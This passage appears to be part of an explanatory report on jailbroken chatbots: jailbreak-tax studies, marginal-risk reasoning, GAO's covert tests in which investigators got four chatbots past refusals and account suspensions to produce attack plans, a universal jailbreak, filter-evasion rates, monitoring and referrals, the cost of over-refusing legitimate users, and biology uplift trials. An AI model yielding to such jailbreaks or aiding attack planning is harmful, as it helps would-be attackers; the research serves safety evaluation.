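A year later, Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different result in newer models. It measured the jailbreak tax for 28 jailbreaks on five biology benchmarks and five Claude models. Many of the jailbreaks came from outside experts whom the company had invited to attack its safeguards, so they were more realistic than a purely academic selection. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, to imitate a persistent user.

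| Average loss under a jailbreak | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of original accuracy (the jailbreak tax) | 33.1% | 7.7% |
| In percentage points | 20.4 | 7.1 |

Haiku 4.5 was the weakest model in the study and Opus 4.6 was the strongest. In this setting, Opus 4.6 could reason at length before answering. Its average performance loss from jailbreaking ranged from close to zero on some benchmarks to about 25 percent on others. Even when jailbroken, it beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range model, on all five benchmarks. Someone looking for biological help could therefore get better answers from a jailbroken top model than from a weaker model that never refused.

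Nikolić and colleagues may have seen no such improvement because they compared different sizes of one generation of Llama, while Zhu and colleagues compared models that differed in training as well as size. The two teams also used mostly different jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues found that under the more elaborate jailbreaks, weaker models often failed to identify the question, while stronger ones identified it and could then answer. That explanation fits the trend, but they examined it closely on only one benchmark and three models.

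Zhu and colleagues used 25 forbidden biology requests to test whether their jailbreaks got past the filter that Anthropic runs alongside its models. The most worrying result came from the strongest jailbreak, which got past the filter 92 to 100 percent of the time on the three models that had it, while the models lost less than 5 percent of their accuracy. Most of the other jailbreaks almost never got past it. The filter protected people from those, so it hardly mattered how little accuracy the models lost.

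The study tested only one family of models, made by the company that ran the study. Zhu and colleagues expect the same trend in other models but haven't shown it. The questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones, and a model might lose more or less accuracy on dangerous questions. They were also all multiple-choice, so a model guessing at random among four options would still get about a quarter right, and recognizing a correct answer is easier than writing out a procedure from scratch. Keeping the best of ten scores also slightly overstates the jailbroken models' accuracy, because a real user has no answer key to show which wording worked best.

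Jailbreaks still reduced performance more on harder kinds of work. Across all the models, accuracy fell by 21.8 percent of its original level on the benchmark that required the most reasoning, and by 12 percent on the one that mostly tested recall. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model carried out as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent.

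### What errors are worth as protection

When jailbroken answers were often wrong, a person who wanted to do harm had to find the mistakes before acting on them. Experts might manage that, but they also need a chatbot less. Errors therefore protected best against novices, who could gain the most new ability from an accurate chatbot. Developers never designed this protection, and it is now weakening. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers stop relying on it in safety cases, their arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

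Jailbroken models may do worse on long tasks than their scores on single questions suggest. If a model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole procedure right about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. These numbers are invented, and in practice both people and models can notice mistakes and go back to fix them. But for the same reason, a jailbreak that lowers a model's quiz score by a few points could ruin a long task, and a model that makes slightly fewer mistakes could become much more useful for one.

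Even if an answer is correct, a person may not be able to carry it out, and only trials with human participants can measure whether they can. People can also be hurt by following wrong answers. Some output, such as fake sexual images, does harm by being made, even if it contains errors.

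## The argument that the information is already public

Even a perfectly accurate answer does little damage if the person asking could easily have got it elsewhere. People who think refusals are pointless often say this about bomb recipes and hacking guides, which were on the internet long before ChatGPT. Set out in full, their argument has three premises:

1. What the chatbot tells the user is already public.
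2. The user could find it, combine it and understand it with about the same effort.
3. If the chatbot refused, the user would get it elsewhere.

They conclude that the jailbreak adds no risk.

The argument holds for some requests. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot to learn how to pick a cheap padlock gains almost nothing, because for years hobbyists have posted videos showing how. But the argument only applies to output that helps someone act, not to fake sexual images or conversations that harm the user.

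The argument also assumes that people who could find the information would do so. Most adults could learn Portuguese from free material online, but very few do. If a crime takes three weeks of dull reading to plan, many people who like the idea of it will give up.

### Working out the marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm expected with the jailbroken chatbot minus the harm expected at the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to commit a certain kind of fraud. With only a search engine, 100 of them persist until they have a workable plan, and one plan in ten succeeds, so there are 10 frauds. With a jailbroken chatbot, 300 of them reach a workable plan, and one in ten still succeeds, so there are 30 frauds. The marginal risk is 20 frauds, because the chatbot kept 200 people from giving up, even though it revealed nothing secret and didn't improve the plans.

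Now suppose the company fixes the jailbreak, but an uncensored model exists that works just as well. Anyone who switches to it does as well as before, and everyone else goes back to searching.

| What people do without the jailbreak | Frauds at the baseline | Frauds with the jailbreak | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them search | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Half switch to the uncensored model | 20 | 30 | 10 |
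| All of them switch | 30 | 30 | 0 |

The last row is the only one in which the jailbreak adds no risk. If the substitute is worse, or some people don't bother to install it, the jailbreak adds some risk. The marginal risk can also be negative. If the chatbot's plans contained mistakes that a careful searcher would have avoided, or if the company noticed the fraudsters and called the police, there might be fewer frauds with the jailbreak than without it.

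Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues applied this reasoning to open-weight models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked anyone warning about such a model to identify the threat, describe the risk and defenses that exist without the model, show evidence of the risk the model adds, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state their assumptions. Defenses can change the result a lot. If banks stop half of the frauds in the example, the marginal risk in the first row falls from 20 to 10.

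Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research available at the time was not good enough to show how much risk open models added beyond that of older technology. This gap in the evidence is equally compatible with a small or a large added risk, though defenders of open models sometimes cite it as reassurance.

### Facts, and what a chatbot makes from them

Most of the facts in a chatbot's answers are probably public, since models learn largely from public text. But some public facts are much harder to find and use than others. A fact on page 340 of a scanned manual in a language the user can't read is public, but for most people it is not available in the way that a fact on the first page of Google's results is.

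Much of what people get from a jailbroken chatbot did not exist until they asked for it, even if all the information behind it was public. Examples include a fraudulent email to a particular accountant about a particular invoice, a program to attack one company's server, and a plan for a given town on a given day. Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, makes a similar point in *Proceed with Caution*, the university's summary of a study he led with Michael Fire. He warns that models with better reasoning can now "connect the dots" and turn innocuous fragments into new harmful content.

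US secrecy rules have long treated a collection of information as more sensitive than its parts. Executive Order 13526, from 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals a connection that the separate items do not.

But the danger of new material depends partly on how easily the user could have written it without a chatbot. Someone fluent can write a threatening letter in ten minutes, so a chatbot adds little. It adds more for a fraudster who writes poor English or wants 5,000 different letters within hours.

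OpenAI has stopped treating public availability as a sufficient reason to answer. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who carried them out. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), this applies even when the detail is available elsewhere online. ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. Each fact about an attack might be in a newspaper, but a reconstruction puts the facts in order for somebody who may want to copy the attack.

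### Searching compared with asking

A harmless task shows how much work each method takes. Imagine somebody who wants to fit a wood-burning stove in an old cottage and knows nothing about stoves.

People have to find the information first. Search engines work best for people who know the right words, and a beginner who has never heard of a flue liner won't search for one. But they can tell a chatbot that they have an old chimney and want a stove, and learn the terms from its reply. Then they have to decide what to trust. A search might turn up a manufacturer's brochure, advice from a builder in a country with different regulations and a forum argument from 2011 that all disagree. A chatbot gives a single answer, which saves time if the answer is good.

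The reader then has to combine the advice from different pages. If one page covers chimneys and another covers ventilation, the reader must work out which job comes first and whether the two pages are compatible. A chatbot does this in seconds, and it can adapt the plan to a low ceiling, a thatched roof and a budget of £900, which no web page will do. A builder or a helpful stranger on a forum would also adapt the plan, but someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid people who might wonder why they are asking.

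Search is better for catching mistakes. Web pages often show who wrote them and when, and some have comments from readers who followed the instructions and regretted it. The beginner can check one page against another, or watch a video to see what a properly fitted stove looks like. A chatbot's answer offers fewer clues, and some jailbreaks make mistakes more common, so the beginner may not notice a wrong step until the room fills with smoke. They can then describe the smoke to the chatbot and ask what went wrong, which they can't do with a web page. Many chatbots now also link to their sources, but this only helps people who open the links.

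Search engines also rarely refuse. Any time that a person spends getting past refusals, or replacing a banned account, counts against the chatbot.

Finding a single simple fact therefore takes similar effort with either method, but the chatbot's advantage grows with the number of pieces that someone has to fit together. The advantage also depends on the person. An experienced stove fitter would gain little from either method. Researchers have run experiments that compare people using AI with people using only the internet, which measure the difference much better than reasoning from the cottage example.

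The comparison is also getting harder to define because Google has put AI-written summaries above many of its search results since 2024, so a person who "just searches" often reads an AI answer first. Suppose that, because of these summaries, people who only search commit 25 frauds instead of 10. The marginal risk of the jailbroken chatbot then drops from 20 to 5, but nobody is any safer. Similarly, if each company compares its new model with the models already on sale, each can truthfully report that its own release adds little risk while the total keeps rising.

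Today's search engines are still the right baseline for a company deciding whether to fix a particular jailbreak. But estimating how much AI has added to crime overall requires a comparison with a world that has no AI, including in its search results.

### The US government's covert tests

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's audit office, tested how quickly chatbots could assemble public information into a plan for an attack. It published the results in *Artificial Intelligence* on November 18, 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is expected to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, had requested the work.

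In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used chatbots according to April usage statistics, without telling the companies. After talking to experts, they chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage. GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

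All four chatbots produced a plan, each in under 12 hours. Their safeguards responded in every case by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO calls common. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that one of those experts was the commander of a city fire department's bomb squad. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, said the experts had confirmed that both kinds of plan would work.

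GAO accepted that the information was already public, but said the chatbots could turn it into viable plans within hours, which would otherwise take weeks or months.

The evidence for that second judgment is weaker. GAO's summary doesn't describe any group of investigators who attempted the same plans with only a search engine, and it doesn't explain where "weeks or months" comes from. It may be a sound estimate by people who know how long such planning takes, but only the 12 hours was measured, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If a capable investigator with a search engine needed four days, the chatbots would still have saved time, though much less than GAO suggests.

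To settle this, GAO would need to give the same scenarios to equally experienced people, have half use a chatbot and half a search engine, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which tool each person had used. It would also have to decide how to handle the AI summaries in the search results.

The tests were also limited because the investigators ran each chatbot only once, so the results show what was possible but not how often an attempt would succeed. GAO noted that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and a professional investigator is probably more patient and methodical than most would-be attackers. The plans also contained errors. The Associated Press reported that one had roads in the wrong place, and that visits to another site had revealed a physical obstacle (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist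 attacks*). GAO still judged the plans viable overall, and an attacker could also have visited the sites.

The companies mostly replied that their products had improved since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but objected to GAO's comparison between chatbots and told GAO it could not verify the findings. Outsiders can't verify them either, because GAO withheld its prompts and the names of the chatbots that produced each plan. Withholding these details was a sensible precaution, and ABC News reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request.

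One company told GAO that, of more than 300 of the investigators' prompts, about a third had received benign answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected to something less harmful. These categories cover all the prompts, but none of them accounts for the answers that made up the plan. Either the company's figures were too rough to show those answers, or some of the answers it considered benign were useful to an attacker. FedScoop quoted Walsh as saying that the breakdown was "almost showing off their safeguards", but that the investigators had got what they were after.

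How much the saved time matters depends on where would-be attackers usually fail. GAO's tests covered only planning, and a plan does not supply the money, materials or nerve to carry out an attack. If most people who fantasize about an attack drop the idea while planning it, a chatbot that cuts planning to a day could lead to many more attempts. If most fail later, for instance because they are caught buying supplies, faster planning would change much less.

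### Whether refused users would go elsewhere

Someone ChatGPT refuses to help can use a search engine, download an uncensored model, or remove the refusals from an open-weight model. GAO warned in 2025 that cybercriminals can modify generative AI systems for malicious use.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

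GAO ran its tests about eight months ago. If either figure roughly holds for this kind of planning, anyone can now download a model about as capable as the ones that produced GAO's plans. Nobody has shown that it does, since both figures come from benchmarks that measure other things. The companies say they have improved their safeguards since the spring, but that is limited reassurance, because a better safeguard on ChatGPT doesn't affect a model someone has downloaded.

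A few months' lag still matters for tasks that only the newest models can do. A person who needs a model that capable has a reason to jailbreak a closed one, especially since Anthropic's researchers found that a jailbroken top model can beat a weaker one that is not jailbroken. The lag doesn't matter for an ordinary phishing email, because models could write one years ago. So refusals by the leading chatbots protect people best against the hardest tasks, and only until open-weight models catch up. That delay can be useful if defenders spend it fixing the weaknesses that the new model can find.

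Running a private model also takes some effort. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so most people would have to rent servers, which usually means giving payment details to another company. Smaller versions run on a laptop but are less capable. Hobbyists can easily remove a model's refusals or find a copy without them, but other people would find this a nuisance. A group that has spent a year planning an attack will put up with the effort, but an angry teenager acting on impulse may not.

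Fire and Rokach's team at Ben-Gurion was more alarmed. They described a universal jailbreak, one that works on many models, and reported that it got several leading chatbots to give illicit answers about theft, drugs, insider trading and hacking. They also warned of uncensored models, which they call "dark" language models. People distribute some of these on the dark web as tools for fraud and cyberattacks. Rokach said dark AI can be more dangerous than unlicensed weapons. When the team told leading companies about the jailbreak, one did not reply and others dismissed it as non-critical.

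According to the university, however, the experiment tested mainstream chatbots. It shows that those could be jailbroken, but it doesn't measure how good the dark models are or how many people use them. Fire called the accessibility and depth of the answers unprecedented, but the university's account doesn't compare them with what people could already find through a search engine or in a library. The study also dates from 2025, so the models it tested are now old.

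The study's two warnings are also in tension, because a criminal who can easily get a good dark model doesn't need to jailbreak ChatGPT. Jailbreaks of mainstream chatbots matter more if dark models are poor or hard to find. Either way, it makes sense for companies to filter dangerous material out of the training data or make a trained model forget it, as the team recommends. If that worked, the knowledge would also be missing from downloaded copies, whereas someone can edit a model to remove its refusals. Users could still search for the missing material and give it to the model, so this would slow people down more than stop them.

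### What a company can do that a private copy cannot

When someone uses a chatbot on a company's servers, the company can monitor the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes how the company trains its models to respond safely, runs systems that detect possible risk of harm, and acts against users who break its policies. A jailbreak defeats the training but not necessarily the other two measures. The model may produce the forbidden answer while another system flags the conversation for review, and the user has no way of knowing.

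OpenAI can also contact the police. In its post of October 30, 2026, it said it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about 15 a week. OpenAI can't make such a referral when someone runs a model on their own computer.

It is hard to tell whether 200 referrals is a lot. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no way to check the number independently. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, so this would be roughly one referral for every 3.5 million users. That could mean that dangerous users are rare, that OpenAI misses most of them, or that it refers only the most urgent cases.

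The figure also doesn't show how many of these people had jailbroken a chatbot. A man who tells ChatGPT plainly that he is going to kill his brother gives OpenAI a reason to call the police, even if ChatGPT refuses every request for help. The figure does show that the company sometimes acts on what it sees. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 that will cover the second half of 2026 and may include more detail.

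The numbers are far larger for child sexual abuse. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US federal law requires companies to report such material when they find it. This figure is not really comparable with the previous one, because it counts reports about images and other content, while the previous one counts decisions that someone might be about to hurt a person.

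Records also help investigators after the event. In the same six months, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data and 28 emergency requests. To investigate someone who uses a private model, police have to find and unlock the computer instead.

OpenAI is adding other measures that depend on seeing the conversation. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information they could misuse. It will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. OpenAI says it is still working out how to recognize warning signs reliably. Its post doesn't include figures for how many accounts it has banned for violence or how often it was wrong.

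This monitoring can harm innocent users. Hundreds of millions of people tell chatbots things they would not tell a colleague, and a system that reads their conversations for signs of violence will sometimes flag a crime writer or somebody describing a nightmare. A wrong referral can bring the police to a user's home, which is more serious than the few minutes lost to a wrong refusal.

Monitoring of hosted chatbots works best on people who are careless, impulsive or unaware of it, because a criminal who knows about it may avoid those chatbots. They are also the people least likely to set up a private model, so the argument that refused users will go elsewhere is stronger for well-organized groups than for lone, impatient people.

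### What refusals cost

Most people who ask an alarming question have a decent reason. A nurse may need to know at what dose a common medicine becomes dangerous. A novelist may want a poisoning that a pharmacist would find believable, and someone who studies extremism has to read a lot of extremist material. When a chatbot refuses them, they lose time or do worse work, and a count of attacks prevented doesn't include that harm.

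Their questions can be word for word the same as a poisoner's. Walsh, quoted by FedScoop, said this technology can't currently work out the motive behind a question. Analysts at the Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit that advises public bodies, judged in *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* (2026) that AI models are unlikely to become much safer while keeping their full usefulness for legitimate work. They had only moderate confidence in this judgment and based it on research from August to December 2025, which is a long time ago for these products.

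A clear drawback of OpenAI's new limits on answers about past attacks is that they apply whatever the user's reason for asking. A historian or local reporter who wants help reconstructing a massacre will get the same restricted answer as an admirer of the killer. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims and how to spot warning signs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask a chatbot the same question and ten of them mean harm. If the chatbot refuses everyone, six of the ten get the answer elsewhere and four give up. The refusal has stopped four people and annoyed 9,990 who meant no harm. That is well worth it if the question is about killing a crowd, even if the refusal stops only one person, but not if the question is about shoplifting.

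The claim that the information is already public also weakens the complaint that refusals hurt legitimate users. If searching takes no more effort than asking, the nurse can easily look up the dose in a reference book, which is more reliable anyway. If looking it up takes her an hour longer, then the chatbot would have saved her that hour, and it would have saved the poisoner an hour too. Critics of refusals can reasonably say that the good uses outnumber the bad ones, but they can't also say that the chatbot makes no difference to anyone who means harm.

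Companies can block fewer legitimate users by checking who is asking. Anthropic already lets some cybersecurity and life-science users apply for adjusted safeguards. This suits an established laboratory better than a novelist who has no employer to vouch for her and may not want to explain her plot.

Refusals may also push the most determined users toward models that no company monitors. Suppose a man planning an attack would have asked ChatGPT 40 questions over two months, any of which might have led OpenAI to call the police. If ChatGPT refuses the first and he downloads a model to run privately, OpenAI never sees the other 39. Whether that makes an attack more likely depends on how well the private model works and how good OpenAI is at noticing people like him, and there is little public evidence on either.

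## Experiments comparing AI users with internet-only users

An uplift trial measures how much a chatbot adds to what people can do with the internet alone. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One gets the internet, and the other gets the internet plus one or more AI models. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and experts grade the work without knowing who had a model. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results.

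Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may be better at this sort of work anyway. The internet-only group shows what people could have done without a model, which GAO's covert tests of attack planning did not measure. Blind grading stops experts from marking the AI users up or down because of what they expect. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try.

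A trial also needs enough people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 people succeed with only the internet and 15 out of 100 succeed with a chatbot. Even if the chatbot made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, luck would do so less than once in a thousand trials. Researchers call a result statistically significant when luck alone would rarely produce it, usually less than 5 percent of the time. A small trial can therefore find no significant uplift even when the chatbot does help.

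### Why most of the trials are about biology

Amazon tested one of its own models in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The paper also lists ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of them mainly about biology.

Only 36 of about 210,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years were biological, according to a database cited in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the US research organization RAND. The typical biological attack killed nobody. Researchers study these attacks because the worst case is so bad, as the title of *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) suggests.

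AI companies also have a practical reason to run these trials. Several have published safety frameworks that tie a model's release to how much it could help a non-expert make such a weapon, and an uplift trial is the most direct way to measure that. Biology suits this kind of experiment because the skills involved overlap with ordinary laboratory work, so researchers can test people on harmless tasks.

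### The first trials

RAND and OpenAI both published trials in January 2024. In RAND's trial, 12 teams of three people played attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each had the internet and a different AI model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. Eight experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

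Plans made with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than plans made with the internet alone, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64 percent of the time. No plan was good enough for an attacker to use. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help plan a biological attack.

That was a strong conclusion to draw from comparing eight plans with four. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have made plans anywhere from about 0.8 points better to 1.2 points worse. The people on a team seemed to matter more than the tools they had. Three extra teams with unusual mixtures of skills all had a model and worked on the same scenario, and their scores ranged from 1.25 to 5.24.

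OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with more people and much shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 people with at least one university course in biology, and randomly gave half of each group GPT-4. Everyone answered five research questions, which took about 20 to 30 minutes each. Blind graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students.

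Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons. OpenAI acknowledged that with about 25 people in each group, the trial could detect only very large effects. It also noted that the usual statistical tests are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, while in this field missing a real danger could do far more harm. GPT-4 did not save people any time, but the questions took only about half an hour, so there was little time to save.

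These results are now mainly of historical interest because both trials used models from 2023.

### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest published trial of hands-on work, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus. Their only training on the laboratory itself was in safety, and they had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves.

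Seventy-seven people could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI summaries in search results. Two coordinators kept the grading blind by collecting the samples under code names and mixing the two groups' samples before anyone assessed them.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 AI users (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 internet-only users (6.6 percent). AI users were therefore 0.79 times as likely to finish, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This means the data are roughly consistent with any effect from the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to raising it to more than two and a half times the internet-only rate.

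The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculated afterwards that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

The researchers looked for smaller gains as well:

- AI users had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants.
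- The clearest gain was in growing cells, at which 69 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others. AI users also succeeded about six days earlier on average.
- When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of AI users completed 21 of them.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI would make a person 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

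The count of 21 out of 22 is less conclusive than it sounds because the steps follow one another, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead in the later steps. The researchers also made this detailed comparison to explore the data after the main test had found nothing. Getting further could still matter in practice. A person stuck at step six after eight weeks might finish with another eight, while someone who never got past choosing materials probably would not.

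*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of when models should refuse biology questions, interprets the trial similarly. It notes that the many failures in both groups weakened the statistics, and that AI could still provide some uplift.

The participants' opinions suggest why the models didn't help more. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A manual skill is much easier to learn by watching somebody do it than by reading a description. Between the second week and the eighth, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while internet-only users became more convinced that a model would have helped. In the task that involved the most design work, AI users submitted their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right materials, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

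### Written and computer-based tasks

A trial published in the same month found a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a desk. The problems were "dual-use", meaning that the knowledge has both legitimate and harmful applications. Participants had from 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the problem.

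The paper's main result is that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), so it overstates the difference in accuracy. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, or about three and a half times as high. That is still a large gain, but the AI users got most answers wrong.

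AI users did better on seven of the eight sets. On the other, the 13-hour task, they scored 53 percent and the internet-only group scored 58 percent. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because the study gave everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If so, much of a model's value lies in finding the right source.

The design was weaker than that of the laboratory trial. The researchers randomly assigned the 47 people who did the long computer-based tasks, but only ten people, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered the roughly 200 written questions. These ten alternated between using AI and not using it, which accounts for differences in ability but doesn't make up for the small sample. Some of the 57 participants had worked on testing or prompting AI models before, so they may have used them better than most novices would.

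Novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets with expert scores. On one set of practical virology questions, the novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, and the experts scored 22 percent. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had up to an hour and a half on three of those four sets and longer on the other. The experts might well have done better with as much time.

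On most of the question sets with scores for models working alone, the best model outscored the novices who had AI help. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 49 percent and the AI-assisted novices averaged 25 percent. The novices sometimes doubted correct answers or failed to draw out the models' best answers, so the trial may have underestimated how much a person could gain by learning to use the models well, or just by copying their answers.

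The paper's summary also reports that 89.6 percent of AI users had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The full results describe this figure more cautiously, as the share who gave no indication of difficulty in their written comments, which AI software sorted. Participants were given suggested topics for these comments, including when the models had been unhelpful or frustrating, but the suggestions did not mention safeguards. Some people may have met refusals and not thought them worth mentioning.

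The figure also does not mean that nine in ten people jailbroke the models. The virology questions, for example, leave out explicitly hazardous material, so a model might answer them without a jailbreak. The figure suggests that safeguards rarely hindered people asking questions like these, which is worrying if the answers are useful to an attacker. It does not show whether the same people would have succeeded with an openly dangerous request.

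Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter a determined user better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. But a researcher or doctor who asked the same question would get the wrong answer too, and might act on it.

### Why the two results can both be right

The two trials measured different things, so the models could have helped a lot in one and very little in the other. Chance in the laboratory trial is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 AI users in that trial would have finished, but only four did. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, but large enough to make a 4.16-fold increase very unlikely.

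The main difference is probably between written and manual work. A person can give a model a written question and copy the answer, but in a laboratory they have to carry out the instructions themselves, notice when something looks wrong, and describe the problem well enough for the model to help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two trials and suggests uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

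Both trials used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the gap. Their age may help explain why both trials found more signs of uplift than RAND did with models from 2023.

Participants also varied widely in how much they used the models. In the laboratory, some hardly used them, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. Such limited use could have reduced the uplift. But people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task on which enough people succeeded for Hong and colleagues to check. This doesn't settle the question, because heavy use may have been a sign of struggling as much as of skill.

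Both sets of results probably understate how well today's models do on written tasks. In November 2026, the US company Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on the current versions of some of the same question sets. The models scored between 48 and 61 percent on questions about human pathogens, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the earlier trial, models averaged 41 percent on this subject and experts averaged 31 percent. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Nobody has published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models, so there is no comparable evidence that people using them have become better at laboratory work.

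### Trials run by AI companies

Companies also run uplift trials before they release models, and report some of them in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. In 2025 Anthropic compared groups of eight to ten people as they planned how to obtain a biological weapon. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it, and people using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Zhang and colleagues say the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Opus 4. The groups were too small for a precise estimate, but a company doesn't need to be certain that a danger is real before adding a safeguard.

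Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, was far larger, with 527 non-experts. They wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks while playing an invented attacker with a limited budget. One group used only public tools such as a search engine, another had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then improved it with the model. Experts graded the plans blind.

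Amazon decided in advance to count uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least a tenth of the scoring scale. The model also had to help both the people starting from scratch and the people improving a plan. The model met this standard only in the radiological field. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and reports that a repeat test no longer found uplift above the threshold.

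The standard for material uplift was strict. A model would have passed even if it greatly helped people write a first plan, as long as it did little for people who already had one. In the chemical field, the model improved the practical side of existing plans but not their science, and Amazon did not count this as material uplift. A strict standard guards against false alarms, but OpenAI had warned in 2024 that missing a danger was the more serious error.

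The trial also showed that judging a model by its answers alone can be misleading. Depending on the field, experts rated 19 to 69 percent of the instruction they assessed as at least equal to an expert's. But in three of the four fields, people with the model did not produce materially better plans than people without it. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a basic ability of such models and does not by itself show uplift.

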